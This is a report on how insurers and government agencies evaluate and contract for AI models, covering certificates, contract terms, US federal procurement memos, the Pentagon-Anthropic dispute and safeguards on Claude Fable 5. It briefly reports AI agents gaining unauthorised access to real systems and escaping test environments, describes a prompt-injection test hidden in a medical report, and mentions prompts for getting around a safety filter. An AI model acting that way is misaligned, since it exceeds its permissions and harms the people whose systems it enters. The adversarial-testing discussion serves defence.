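An insurer's security team usually begins by sending the supplier a questionnaire. The team typically asks about encryption, staff access and subcontractors, as well as where the supplier keeps data, whether it trains models on that data and how soon it would report a breach. Many companies use a standard list, such as the one the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes for cloud services. It consists of yes-or-no questions about the supplier's controls, and a supplier can answer them once and send the answers to every customer.

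Certificates replace some of these answers with an outsider's opinion. SOC 2 is an independent accountant's report on a service company's controls. It always covers security, and the supplier chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, which makes it better evidence.

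ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, covers AI specifically. A company that holds the certificate has shown an auditor that it has policies for AI, people responsible for them and procedures for assessing the risks of its systems. The auditor certifies the company's management of AI, not any particular model, so two suppliers could both hold the certificate even if one's model invented an insurance exclusion in 1% of letters and the other's in 8%.

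Both certificates help with the data-protection half of what Menlo's survey called "security and safety", because the insurer can't inspect a supplier's data centres and an auditor's opinion is worth more than the supplier's own. Neither certificate is evidence that the model will write better letters for the claims department.

### What a supplier's contract promises

A supplier's business contract normally covers how it may use the customer's data. *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist*, by the contract-rating company TermScout, describes how some suppliers rule out training on customers' data, while others keep broad rights to use it for "service improvement". TermScout has no settled norm to rate these clauses against. Suppliers also change their terms quickly. Some had updated theirs by the time Legal Evolution published *Fine print face off* (2024), which compared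 the commercial terms of the leading models.

A copyright indemnity is a promise to cover the customer's losses if somebody sues over what the model wrote. Terms.law's *AI Vendor Contract Red Flag Scanner*, a contract-review checklist, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as offering one to enterprise customers. Requiring an indemnity can therefore rule out a smaller supplier that lacks one, but it gives the insurer little reason to prefer one of these four to another. The indemnity also matters more to a company that publishes advertisements or software than to one that writes claims letters.

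Uptime promises are easy to check. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month, and a supplier that misses it usually credits the buyer's bill. The promise covers only whether the service responds, so a supplier can meet it even if the model's answers are wrong.

Most software contracts cap the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees, according to TermScout, which would limit an insurer that pays $2 million a year to recovering $2 million if something went wrong. If the insurer sent as many messages as Allstate and its model disclosed a customer's details in one of every 10,000, it would make about 1,800 disclosures a year, and the cap would cover about $1,100 for each. Compensation, legal costs and a regulator's fine could easily exceed that. Terms.law considers one to two years' fees the norm for large customers, with exceptions for matters such as confidentiality.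 An exception written with hackers in mind might not cover a model that mixes up two policyholders, depending on the wording.

Suppliers also typically give about five months' notice before they withdraw a model, based on dates that Zhang and colleagues collected. Tursio once had only three months, which would be very tight for an insurer with 40 workflows to adapt and retest.

### How often these terms appear

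In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Olga Mack, an affiliate of Stanford's centre for legal technology, used TermScout's data to compare a sample of AI suppliers' contracts with ordinary software contracts.

| Term | AI contracts | Ordinary software contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier may use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |
| Cap on the supplier's liability | 88% | 81% |
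| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Indemnity for intellectual property claims | 33% | Not given |
| Warranty that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commitment to obey all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

The AI contracts favour the supplier more than ordinary software contracts do on every term that Mack compares. The warranty is the closest term to a promise about performance, but it covers only what the supplier chose to write in its documentation. Mack reports that suppliers resist stricter warranties because a model's output varies from one request to the next.

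Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts behind these percentages, but the smallest sample that could produce all of them is 24. With 24 contracts, the margin of error around the 33% would be about 19 points either way. The sample may also include companies that build products on other companies' models, which could explain why so few offer an indemnity when the largest suppliers all do. TermScout sells ratings of contract terms, so it benefits when buyers worry about them.

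Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, counted terms more carefully, but they used the public terms of 86 AI products, collected between January and May 2025. At least two research assistants read each set. They left out products such as IBM Watson, whose maker relies on private contracts, and cloud services such as Microsoft Azure's, so the sample is mostly terms that a person accepts by clicking "I agree".

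Those terms are much harsher than the ones large companies negotiate. In 75 of the 86, the user must indemnify the supplier. Only the suppliers of Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot promise to indemnify the user, and only in certain circumstances. All but two of the 86 exclude or limit warranties, and 73 try to rule out claims for negligence. Under Claude's public terms, for example, use is "solely at your own risk". Most suppliers can also change the terms at any time, while users can't.

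The insurer's contract would replace such terms for the accounts it pays for. But an adjuster who pastes a claim file into a personal account accepts the public terms, which in 73 of the 86 products give the supplier a licence to use the material. A single supplier's terms can also differ greatly between free and paying users. The video company Luma takes a full copyright licence over what its free users submit, but only the right to "use, host, and store" what paying users submit.

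### The American rule that requires testing

Companies' contracts are private, but governments publish their buying rules. The main US rules are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memo M-25-22 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memo applies to bids that federal agencies have invited, and contracts they have extended, since 30 September 2025.

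M-25-22 calls for more evidence about the buyer's own task than any certificate does. Before inviting bids, agencies should look for demonstrations in conditions close to real use. When comparing offers, they must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must let the agency keep evaluating the system, perhaps every three or six months. In its own evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined, which should resemble the real work and stay hidden from the supplier.

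This is effectively a golden set, and keeping it secret protects it from contamination. But an agency that tests a model through a supplier's API has to send its test cases to that supplier, so it may not be able to hide them fully. The memo helps reduce this risk by requiring contracts to permanently ban suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's private data unless the agency agrees.

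M-25-22 also covers upgrades, which private companies' lawyers seldom review. It encourages but does not require agencies to make suppliers either meet performance standards before releasing a new version or return to the old version if the new one falls short. It also suggests that agencies consider asking for notice before a supplier adds new AI features.

The rules are stricter for what the government calls high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people, such as whether they get credit, insurance or housing. Suppliers must give the agency enough information to assess the system's impact, and the contract must require a minimum set of risk controls. Under a similar definition, an insurer's model for deciding claims would probably count as high-impact, but its letter-drafting tool might not.

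Contracts must include terms that guard against lock-in, such as the right to move data and models to another supplier. The memo also suggests favouring bidders that avoid minimum spending requirements and exclusive discounts, which make cloud contracts hard to leave.

M-25-22 sets no minimum number of test cases and no pass mark, so much depends on how agencies carry out the testing. An agency could compare two systems on 100 cases, too few to reliably detect a gap smaller than about eight points, and still comply. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, argues that memos like this need "intermediate instruments", meaning practical tools that turn principles into procedures. A standard test size would be one such tool. M-25-22 ordered the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other agencies to buy through, to build an online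 collection of tools and sample contract terms, but only executive branch agencies can use it. Suppliers can't stop an agency from sharing test results internally, but the memo doesn't require the agency to publish them, and a state insurance regulator or private insurer with a similar task can't learn from unpublished results.

### The rule on "unbiased" models

A second memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), concerns how models behave. It explains how agencies should apply the two principles for buying language models in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025. The principles are truth-seeking, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

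For a rule about behaviour, M-26-04 asks for surprisingly little evidence of it. In every invitation to bid, an agency must request four things:

- the developer's acceptable use policy;
- a summary of the model, its data or the system around it, often called a model card;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report biased output, for which a general inbox will do.

Only the model card is likely to contain test results, usually the developer's own benchmark scores. A federal agency that asks for only the minimum is therefore relying on the kind of scores that private buyers distrust.

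An agency that wants more can ask for the results of the supplier's bias tests, the method behind them and the standing instructions the supplier gives the model. For example, a supplier might send the model pairs of requests on political topics and compare the answers. The results would be evidence of how the model behaves, but the agency has to decide that it needs them, and the supplier still runs the tests.

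Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticises M-26-04 on that ground and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The second criticism also seems fair, because agencies have to add the new terms to an existing contract only before extending it, and otherwise should do so "to the extent practicable". An agency with a long contract and no extension coming up could reach December 2027 without changing anything.

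One strength of M-26-04 is that agencies should state that these requirements are material to the contract, which makes it easier to end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a fault. Agencies must also give staff a way to report output that breaks the principles. A supplier therefore risks losing the contract over bad behaviour after the sale, if someone notices it.

### The General Services Administration's clause

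GSA has its own contract clause for language models. It announced the final text on 28 September 2026, and the clause took effect on 19 October, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. The clause is a temporary departure from GSA's own regulations and applies until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, reported that GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main set of standing contracts.

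The clause is mostly about protecting the government's data. Where it applies, it overrides a supplier's own terms of service, including those that users accept with a click. A mid-sized insurer could hardly get a large supplier to agree to that. The contractor must check the subcontractors that handle government data and report a material breach of the clause within 72 hours.

GSA's final AI clause requires less of the model itself than the June draft did. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final text mostly drops that phrase and the ban on building in partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty (Will, 2026,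 *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). An agency that must also meet M-26-04's neutrality principle will probably need to add its own contract term.

Other parts give the government more power. It may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. In the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the supplier fixed the problem. The contractor must report within seven days any change that noticeably increases the model's bias or weakens its safeguards or accuracy.

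That reporting duty comes closer than the ordinary business terms to what the insurer needs after an upgrade. But a supplier will report a decline only if it notices one, and a new version that does better on the supplier's tests could still do worse on one agency's letters. The agency would have to run its own cases to find out, which the clause allows but doesn't require.

### Nearly free offers

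Suppliers have meanwhile made it very cheap for agencies to skip all this. GSA arranged the 2025 deals for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini, at $1 or less per agency, under OneGov, its programme for negotiating directly with suppliers on behalf of the whole government. In October 2026 GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business, the Maryland firm (US)AI, which will offer discounts on licences and pilots until 30 September 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

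A $1 price is in tension with M-25-22's advice to favour bidders that don't offer exclusive discounts. To a manager, spending $5,200 to grade two models' drafts, as the insurer would, seems reasonable before a $2 million contract but absurd before a $1 one. Yet the agency's staff will build habits and prompts around the product at either price, and renewal could cost far more. It makes sense to run the test before the cheap period starts, even though the agency then has the least financial reason to pay for it.

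GSA reduced one obstacle in August 2025 by opening USAi (unrelated to the Maryland firm), a shared platform where agencies could try several suppliers' models at no charge. The platform saves each agency from setting up its own connections to every supplier, but the agency still has to provide its own test cases and people who can grade the answers, which are the expensive part of testing.

### Europe and Britain

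European public buyers can copy optional model clauses into their contracts. The March 2025 edition has a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other AI. Suppliers that accept the full version agree to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and reach accuracy levels that the two sides write into an annex. The clauses can help a buyer most if it bases those levels on results from its own cases, because the supplier then makes a promise about the buyer's own task, whereas copying in the supplier's benchmark scores gives the buyer very little.

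British guidance relies more on advice and questions than on set terms. A government procurement note, first issued in March 2024, suggests asking bidders whether they used AI to write their tender and whether they will use it to provide the service. A supplier could answer these questions fully without providing any evidence that its model works. Guidelines from 2020 advise public bodies to describe the problem they want solved without naming a product, and to plan for lock-in from the start.

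The table sorts the documents by the evidence a buyer gets from each.

| Document | Performance on the buyer's task | The model's behaviour | The supplier's organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | None | None | Audited controls, mainly on security |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | None | None, only procedures for assessing risk | Audited management of AI |
| Usual supplier contract | Rarely, as a warranty | None | Promises on data, uptime and liability |
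| M-25-22 | Tests where practicable, on the agency's data | Some, mainly for high-impact uses | Promises on data and lock-in |
| M-26-04 | None | The developer's documents, and bias tests if the agency asks | Usage policy and a feedback channel |
| GSA's clause | Only if the agency runs tests | Tests at the agency's choice, and notice of decline | Duties on data and subcontractors |
| EU model clauses, full version | Accuracy levels that the parties agree | Risk management and human oversight | Records and documentation |
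| British procurement note | None | None | Whether the supplier uses AI |

Only the government documents call for evidence on the buyer's own task, and they leave most decisions about that evidence to the agency. In principle, M-25-22 would favour the supplier whose model does best on the agency's cases. The certificates favour suppliers that can afford audits, which tend to be established companies, whether or not their models are better.

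### AI that arrives inside other software

Some AI never goes through these checks. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), based on interviews with city employees, found that the AI cities acquire often bypasses the conventional purchasing process. A department might, for example, accept a free trial, buy a subscription too small to need a tender, or find that a supplier has added an assistant to software the city already uses.

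US federal rules treat AI embedded in other products inconsistently. M-25-22 exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor or a navigation app, if they are widely available to the public and have substantial uses besides AI. A word processor that suggests text would probably be exempt, but one that an agency bought mainly for its AI probably would not.

M-26-04 does not exempt AI embedded in common products. Agencies must ask about language models inside any software they buy, although a reseller may not be able to get answers from the developer. The June draft of GSA's contract clause exempted such AI, according to the law firm PilieroMazza, but the final clause covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. A federal agency may therefore have to collect paperwork about its word processor's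 AI assistant and protect the data the assistant handles, without having to test how well it writes.

Embedded AI can more easily go unreviewed at a private company, because the company often buys nothing new. The insurer's software supplier switches on an assistant in an update, and nobody sends a questionnaire or runs a trial. The old contract may not protect the insurer's data either. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* warns that clauses letting a supplier "improve" or "enhance" its product can extend to training AI, unless the customer negotiated explicit limits. If the contract for the insurer's word processor has such a clause, the maker may already have the right to train on every claims letter the adjusters type, even if they never use the assistant.

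## Whether buyers reward safer models

An insurer's security team can refuse a supplier that trains on the insurer's data, because the contract specifies whether the supplier may do so. Buyers have no similar reason to ask whether the model would help a stranger break into a hospital's computers. People call both concerns "safety", so the 46% in Menlo's 2024 survey who changed models for "security and safety" could have meant either.

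### Three meanings of safety

Data protection covers what the supplier does with the buyer's text, and reliability covers how the model behaves in the buyer's work. Harm to outsiders affects people who deal with neither the supplier nor the buyer. For example, a criminal might use the model to attack a hospital, or an insurer's model might put a witness's home address in a claims letter.

The insurer will pay for data protection because a leak brings fines and lawsuits, and for reliability because its adjusters have to correct bad letters. Harm to outsiders costs it money only if somebody makes it pay. Let *H* be the harm that a safeguard prevents each year, *s* the share of that harm that the insurer would otherwise have to pay for, and *C* the extra cost of a model with the safeguard. The insurer saves money by buying it only if

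*sH* > *C*

If a safeguard prevents $1 million of harm and adds $100,000 to the bill, it benefits society as a whole. But an insurer that bears 2% of the harm would save only $20,000, so it would do better to buy the model without the safeguard. The insurer would save money with the safeguard only if it bore more than 10% of the harm.

Law, insurance and publicity can all raise that share. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes, and lost. That chatbot had misled the airline's own customer, but a court might well hold an insurer responsible for exposing a witness too. If a company that sells liability cover could tell which models are safer, it could charge firms less for using them, which would turn the risk of a rare lawsuit into a yearly cost. Publicity works if customers leave after reading about the harm. All three depend on somebody tracing the harm to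 the company.

Buyers have much less reason to reward safer models when another of the supplier's customers does the harm. If an insurer moves its $2 million account to a more careful supplier, a hacker can still use the careless one's model. The insurer could be that hacker's victim, so it has some interest in every supplier having good safeguards. But it benefits from other companies' pressure on suppliers whether or not it adds its own, which economists call a free-rider problem.

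### The case that safety sells

Companies that sell compliance and security products say buyers already reward safety. In *AI Safety Is Becoming a Sales Enabler*, Kairinos (2026) writes that AI governance "reduces buyer hesitation, shortens sales cycles, and wins business". Kairinos runs RAIDS AI, which sells monitoring of AI systems, and wrote the article with the compliance software company Drata. According to the article, buyers now ask how a supplier monitors its AI's output and what happens if a model behaves unexpectedly. These questions are mostly about reliability, and the article gives no sales figures.

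Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president, said in February 2026 that security was "becoming a prerequisite for adoption". Cisco sells security products, but others at the same event agreed. TechTarget's *AI security worries stall enterprise production deployments* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been naive about how slowly companies would adopt AI, and named data access as a top concern. If security worries keep trials from reaching production, a supplier that removes them could sell more even if nobody pays extra for safety.

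Companies can also deal with worries about model safety by limiting where they use AI. The security firm Black Duck assessed 111 organisations and found a 12% rise in the number of teams that rank risks to decide where to allow AI-written code. A company that keeps such code out of its payment system has less reason to care which supplier's model writes it.

*Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a copy of an Anthropic help page, quotes Stripe's security chief as saying that Anthropic was "setting a strong standard" through transparency about data handling and retention. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so the praise doesn't show how common this view is.

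A better argument is that safety for outsiders and safety for the buyer overlap. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer during a test might also exceed its instructions inside the insurer's claims system. A supplier that takes care to prevent harm to outsiders may therefore sell a more reliable product, so even an entirely selfish buyer should want to know how careful the supplier is.

### What security chiefs check

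Sceptics think that buyers reward only what they can see, and that they can't see most harms to outsiders. Buyers could see more by attacking their own AI systems, a practice called adversarial testing. For example, an engineer at an insurer might hide a sentence in a medical report telling the model to approve the claim, then check whether it does.

IANS, which advises security teams, and Artico Search surveyed 113 chief information security officers for *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026). About 71% of the organisations had not yet done adversarial testing of their AI systems, and 37% said it wasn't currently a priority.

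The widely repeated figure that only 29% of organisations have done such testing comes from this survey and is the remainder after the 71%. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) attributes it to an "earlier benchmark study", but IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports it with its other results from the 113 security chiefs, so IANS seems to have published one survey as two reports.

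The 29% is about 33 of the 113 organisations sampled, with a margin of error of about eight points either way if the sample were random. Only 16% listed AI-specific adversarial testing among the controls they use, so some of the 33 had probably tested once without making it routine. By contrast, 66% had a separate AI policy. The organisations that do test are testing systems they already run, so the results may have little influence on which supplier they choose.

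Security chiefs also seem to judge their safety largely by their own defences. Those with mature AI security programmes rated their current risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, and those with immature ones at 7.8. Chiefs who were optimistic about the next two years were more likely to control the budget, have a full team and have managers who understood AI risk. None of these factors is about the supplier, though it is unclear from the published results whether the survey asked about suppliers.

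Other evidence points the same way. In a survey in *The Attack Surface* by Darktrace, which sells security software, the most common concern about AI was exposure of sensitive data, at 61%, and only 34% worried about the integrity of the models. Pan and colleagues surveyed builders, who ranked governance last among their challenges. The IANS survey took place in April and May 2026 (Naidu, *80% of Optimistic CISOs Rate Leadership’s AI Risk Understanding as Fair*), before the launch of Claude Fable 5 and the summer's disclosures of break-ins by AI agents.

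### The Pentagon's penalty for Anthropic

In the clearest dispute over harm to people other than the buyer, the buyer wanted fewer limits. For a time, Claude was the only AI model the US military had authorised for classified work. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic wouldn't allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it would use the model lawfully and refused to accept any further limits from a supplier.

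Ma (2026) reported in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* that President Trump gave the order on 27 February 2026 and gave the Pentagon six months to phase Anthropic out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for firms it suspected of being controlled by foreign states such as China and Russia. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

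The Pentagon could fairly say that an elected government should decide which lawful uses are acceptable, and that Anthropic's limits made its model less dependable in a war. Limits that outsiders regard as safety can therefore be a defect to the buyer.

Anthropic's chief executive said on 5 March that the label covered only customers' use of Claude in military contracts, so the vast majority of customers were unaffected (Amodei, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*). Barbara Booth reported that some defence contractors were dropping Claude as a precaution, and quoted someone whose companies mostly had large defence contracts and were "very strict in their interpretation". The State and Treasury departments also said they would stop using it.

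The analyst Dan Ives told Fortune that enterprises would now "put pencils down on projects" with Anthropic. In a court filing, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". But the investor Patrick Hable expected a net benefit, telling Fortune that Anthropic had lost contracts but won "millions of supporters".

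Ramp's payment records allow a rough test. The figures are shares of Ramp's customers.

| Month | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Under 8% | About 32% |
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | About 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

Anthropic gained 6.3 points in March, the month after the order, which Kharazian calls a record. Ives's prediction clearly failed for these businesses. They weren't necessarily rewarding Anthropic for its principles, though, because February had also set a record and was almost over when the order came. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* puts the largest monthly gain up to October 2025 at 3.6 points, so February's gain must have been larger, and March beat it by less than 2.7 points. If February's pace would have continued anyway, the dispute added less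 than 2.7 points.

A protest against OpenAI also seems unlikely to explain Anthropic's rise in March, because OpenAI's share hardly moved that month. It fell by 2.9 points in April, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, but by then the dispute was more than a month old. VentureBeat attributes Anthropic's rise to its early popularity with engineers and other technical enthusiasts, who then brought it into the rest of their companies.

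These records would not reliably show the losses that Rao feared. Ramp counts every business equally, so gaining a ten-person startup offsets losing a large defence contractor. Menlo, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic's share of API spending rose from 40% to 55% between November 2025 and September 2026. Even a loss of several billion dollars could be hard to spot in a business growing this fast.

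The military's penalty cost Anthropic sales among companies with military work, but other customers kept buying. Those customers may have approved of Anthropic's limits or not cared about them.

### Claude Fable 5 and the data rule

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with two safeguards against misuse. One is a filter that hands some requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) reports that Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions and that it had set the filter to catch some harmless requests.

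The other safeguard required Anthropic to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, or up to two years if it flagged them. Some attacks are visible only across several conversations. An OpenAI executive gave the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, about remote access. The rule overrode contracts in which Anthropic had promised to keep nothing, and customers couldn't opt out.

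Both safeguards mainly protect outsiders, while the buyer bears most of the inconvenience. If the insurer sent 50,000 letters a day and the filter caught 5% of them, a weaker model, which the insurer may not have tested, would write those 2,500 letters. Forrester describes the filter as something buyers depend on but don't operate. It expected the first document security teams shared to be a list of prompts for getting around the filter, since defending systems also requires answers about hacking.

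The data rule caused the bigger public fight. Within days, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the rule (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*). The block applied to internal use of GitHub Copilot, and employees could still use other Claude models whose data Anthropic didn't keep (Kanchwala, 2026, *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). This is unusually clear evidence of what a buyer wanted, because Microsoft gave up the more capable model, kept the same supplier, and named data retention as the reason.

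*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the data retention rule, though it gives no number. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, refused to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions. The rule was a safeguard for outsiders, but it left buyers without an independent score from the foundation.

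In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike its data-logging requirement. It saw a real risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called the requirement essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

OpenAI did not follow, and promised businesses that it would keep none of their data. It also previewed a system in which software looks for suspicious patterns and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal. On 1 September Anthropic relented and announced that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention until it had a replacement ready.

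Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which the company designed with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from the largest US banks. The data can now stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software scans it for misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported on 23 November that businesses could now store the data themselves. Before then, eligible customers had used the models for up to 12 weeks without a safeguard that Anthropic had described as essential in August.

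Buyers, who were defending their own data, got the data rule changed in about three months because it was written into the terms and their security teams could refuse it. Anthropic says that buyers generally understood why it wanted to keep the data, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model on those terms. Stripe, whose security chief had praised the original rule, welcomed the new design because the logs would stay in Stripe's own account.

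The new design probably protects outsiders less well in some cases. An insurer has every reason to act on a warning that a thief is using its login, but it might prefer to keep quiet if the warning is about one of its own managers using the model to break into a competitor's systems. Limiting the system to eligible customers should keep out some bad actors, but not a manager at an eligible company.

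Buyers also accepted these promises without much proof. When the two companies announced their systems, neither had published an independent audit or explained how its software could scan data that its staff couldn't see.

### Break-ins by the suppliers' own agents

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later said it planned an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI also disclosed in 2026 that its agents had left a test environment and hacked other systems.

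These incidents should worry buyers more than the military dispute did. An insurer that lets an agent look up policies, change claims and send letters relies on it to stay within its permissions. But no published survey or payment record seems to measure how customers reacted. Menlo's September survey, more than a month after Anthropic's disclosure, still showed Anthropic far ahead on API spending. That rules out a mass departure, but some customers may have left or delayed new projects.

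Alarmed customers had few good alternatives, since both leading suppliers had reported break-ins and switching between them wouldn't obviously reduce the risk. Many probably reacted as a16z's executives did to earlier fears, by restricting what their agents could do. In August OpenAI paused some of its training of new models because of safety concerns, and Anthropic said it saw no need to do the same. There is no sign yet that either decision won or lost customers.

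Punishing a supplier for a disclosed incident can also backfire. Suppose supplier A's agents break out three times in a year, and A finds and reports all three. Supplier B's agents break out six times, but B looks less carefully and reports only one. A buyer who counts reports would choose B, whose agents break out twice as often, and A would learn to look less carefully too. Reports are useful for comparing suppliers only if the buyer knows how hard each one looked.

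### Several changes at once

Anthropic's sales growth slowed in the summer of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. That would be very fast growth for most companies, but Mowshowitz considers it weak for Anthropic. The data rule was in force for two of the three months, so it is an obvious possible cause.

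Mowshowitz also mentions that customers disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and that some people think businesses use less AI in the summer. Each of these would slow revenue too, so we can't tell from total revenue how much the data rule contributed. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July fall in the same quarter.

The June launch is also hard to interpret because customers got a more capable model, a new price, the filter and the data rule at the same time. In September, Anthropic relaxed the data rule as it launched Fable 5.1 (Willing 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*), and OpenAI launched Astra the same month, so any change in Anthropic's sales would have at least three explanations. Zhang and colleagues found that comparable rival models appear more than once every two weeks, so waiting for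 a quieter period wouldn't help much.

Totals can also hide reactions that cancel out. If 3% of businesses start buying from Anthropic because they admire its limits on military use, and another 3% leave because they fear the government, Anthropic's market share doesn't change, and somebody looking only at that share might conclude that buyers didn't care about the limits.

Comparing groups of customers would give a better answer. Some businesses had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data, and the new rule ended that. For the others, only the model, its price and its filter changed. Suppose 20% of the businesses without these contracts had adopted the previous Claude model within a month, and 30% adopted Fable 5. If the figures for businesses with the contracts were 14% and 12%, adoption rose by 10 points in one group and fell by two in the other. The data rule would then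 have reduced adoption by about 12 points among the businesses it affected, assuming adoption would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

Anthropic and the cloud companies that sell Claude have the records to make this comparison but haven't published it. It would also measure only how much buyers value protecting their own data. Every Fable 5 customer got the filter that protects outsiders from hackers on the same day, so there is no group without it to compare them with.

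## What buyers could demand instead

An insurer that distrusts benchmarks and can't test for rare harms could ask its supplier for better evidence, or for a promise to pay when the model fails. Some customers already get parts of this. The demands differ in what they would reveal, what they would cost and whom they would protect.

### Hidden tests with every attempt reported

Buyers could demand that the supplier let an independent evaluator test the model on unpublished tasks, with the settings it sells to customers. The supplier would also agree in advance that the evaluator may publish every result, and would list every version of the model it submitted.

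Secret tasks can expose contamination, because a model is unlikely to have memorised an answer that was never online. A list of every version a supplier entered would show whether it tested many and advertised only the best. If an insurer knew that a supplier had entered 27 roughly equal versions in Chatbot Arena, the insurer could subtract about 22 points from the top score before comparing it with a rival's.

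Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks secret, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs tests with private questions. OpenAI commissions private tasks for GDPval, its test of professional work, and says this takes a lot of resources. Model fees are a small part of the cost, since running the whole Intelligence Index on GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $3,400.

Outsiders can't check a secret test for faults, but an evaluator could let a second evaluator inspect a sample of the tasks, then publish each batch after retiring it. Keeping the tasks from the supplier is harder, because the supplier receives every question through its API. For this reason, ARC Prize refused to test Claude Fable 5 while Anthropic was storing prompts. Buyers who want independent scores should ask suppliers not to keep evaluators' questions.

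### Enough time for a private test

*Stop chasing AI benchmarks* (Candelon, Evgeniou and colleagues, 2025) advises companies to test models on real customer queries and documents, and to attack them as a hostile user would. It cites Salesforce, which built its own benchmark for tasks such as finding sales leads and summarising service cases. It also describes a company that tested a chatbot for staff questions and traced many of the chatbot's errors to faulty updates in the company's own data. Two of the four authors work for Boston Consulting Group companies, whose past or present clients include some of the firms mentioned.

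Anyone can buy API access by the token, so a buyer rarely needs permission for such a test. At 4 cents a letter for one model and 20 cents for the other, 780 drafts from each would cost the insurer less than $200. But the insurer needs the supplier to provide the service it would be buying, with the same filters, data rules and region, and to wait until the test is over for a commitment.

Grading 1,560 drafts at five minutes each takes 130 hours. Five adjusters who can each spare four hours a week would need six and a half weeks, so a 30-day trial of a chat product would end before they finished.

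If a better model is out by then, the insurer can reuse its golden set to test it. A few weeks' delay also costs much less than adapting 40 workflows to the wrong model.

### A version that stays the same

To pin a version, the insurer has its software request the model by a dated name, and the supplier keeps serving that version until retiring it. If the software requests a general name instead, the supplier can substitute a newer version. The large suppliers offer dated versions through their APIs, but their chat applications generally don't let customers choose one.

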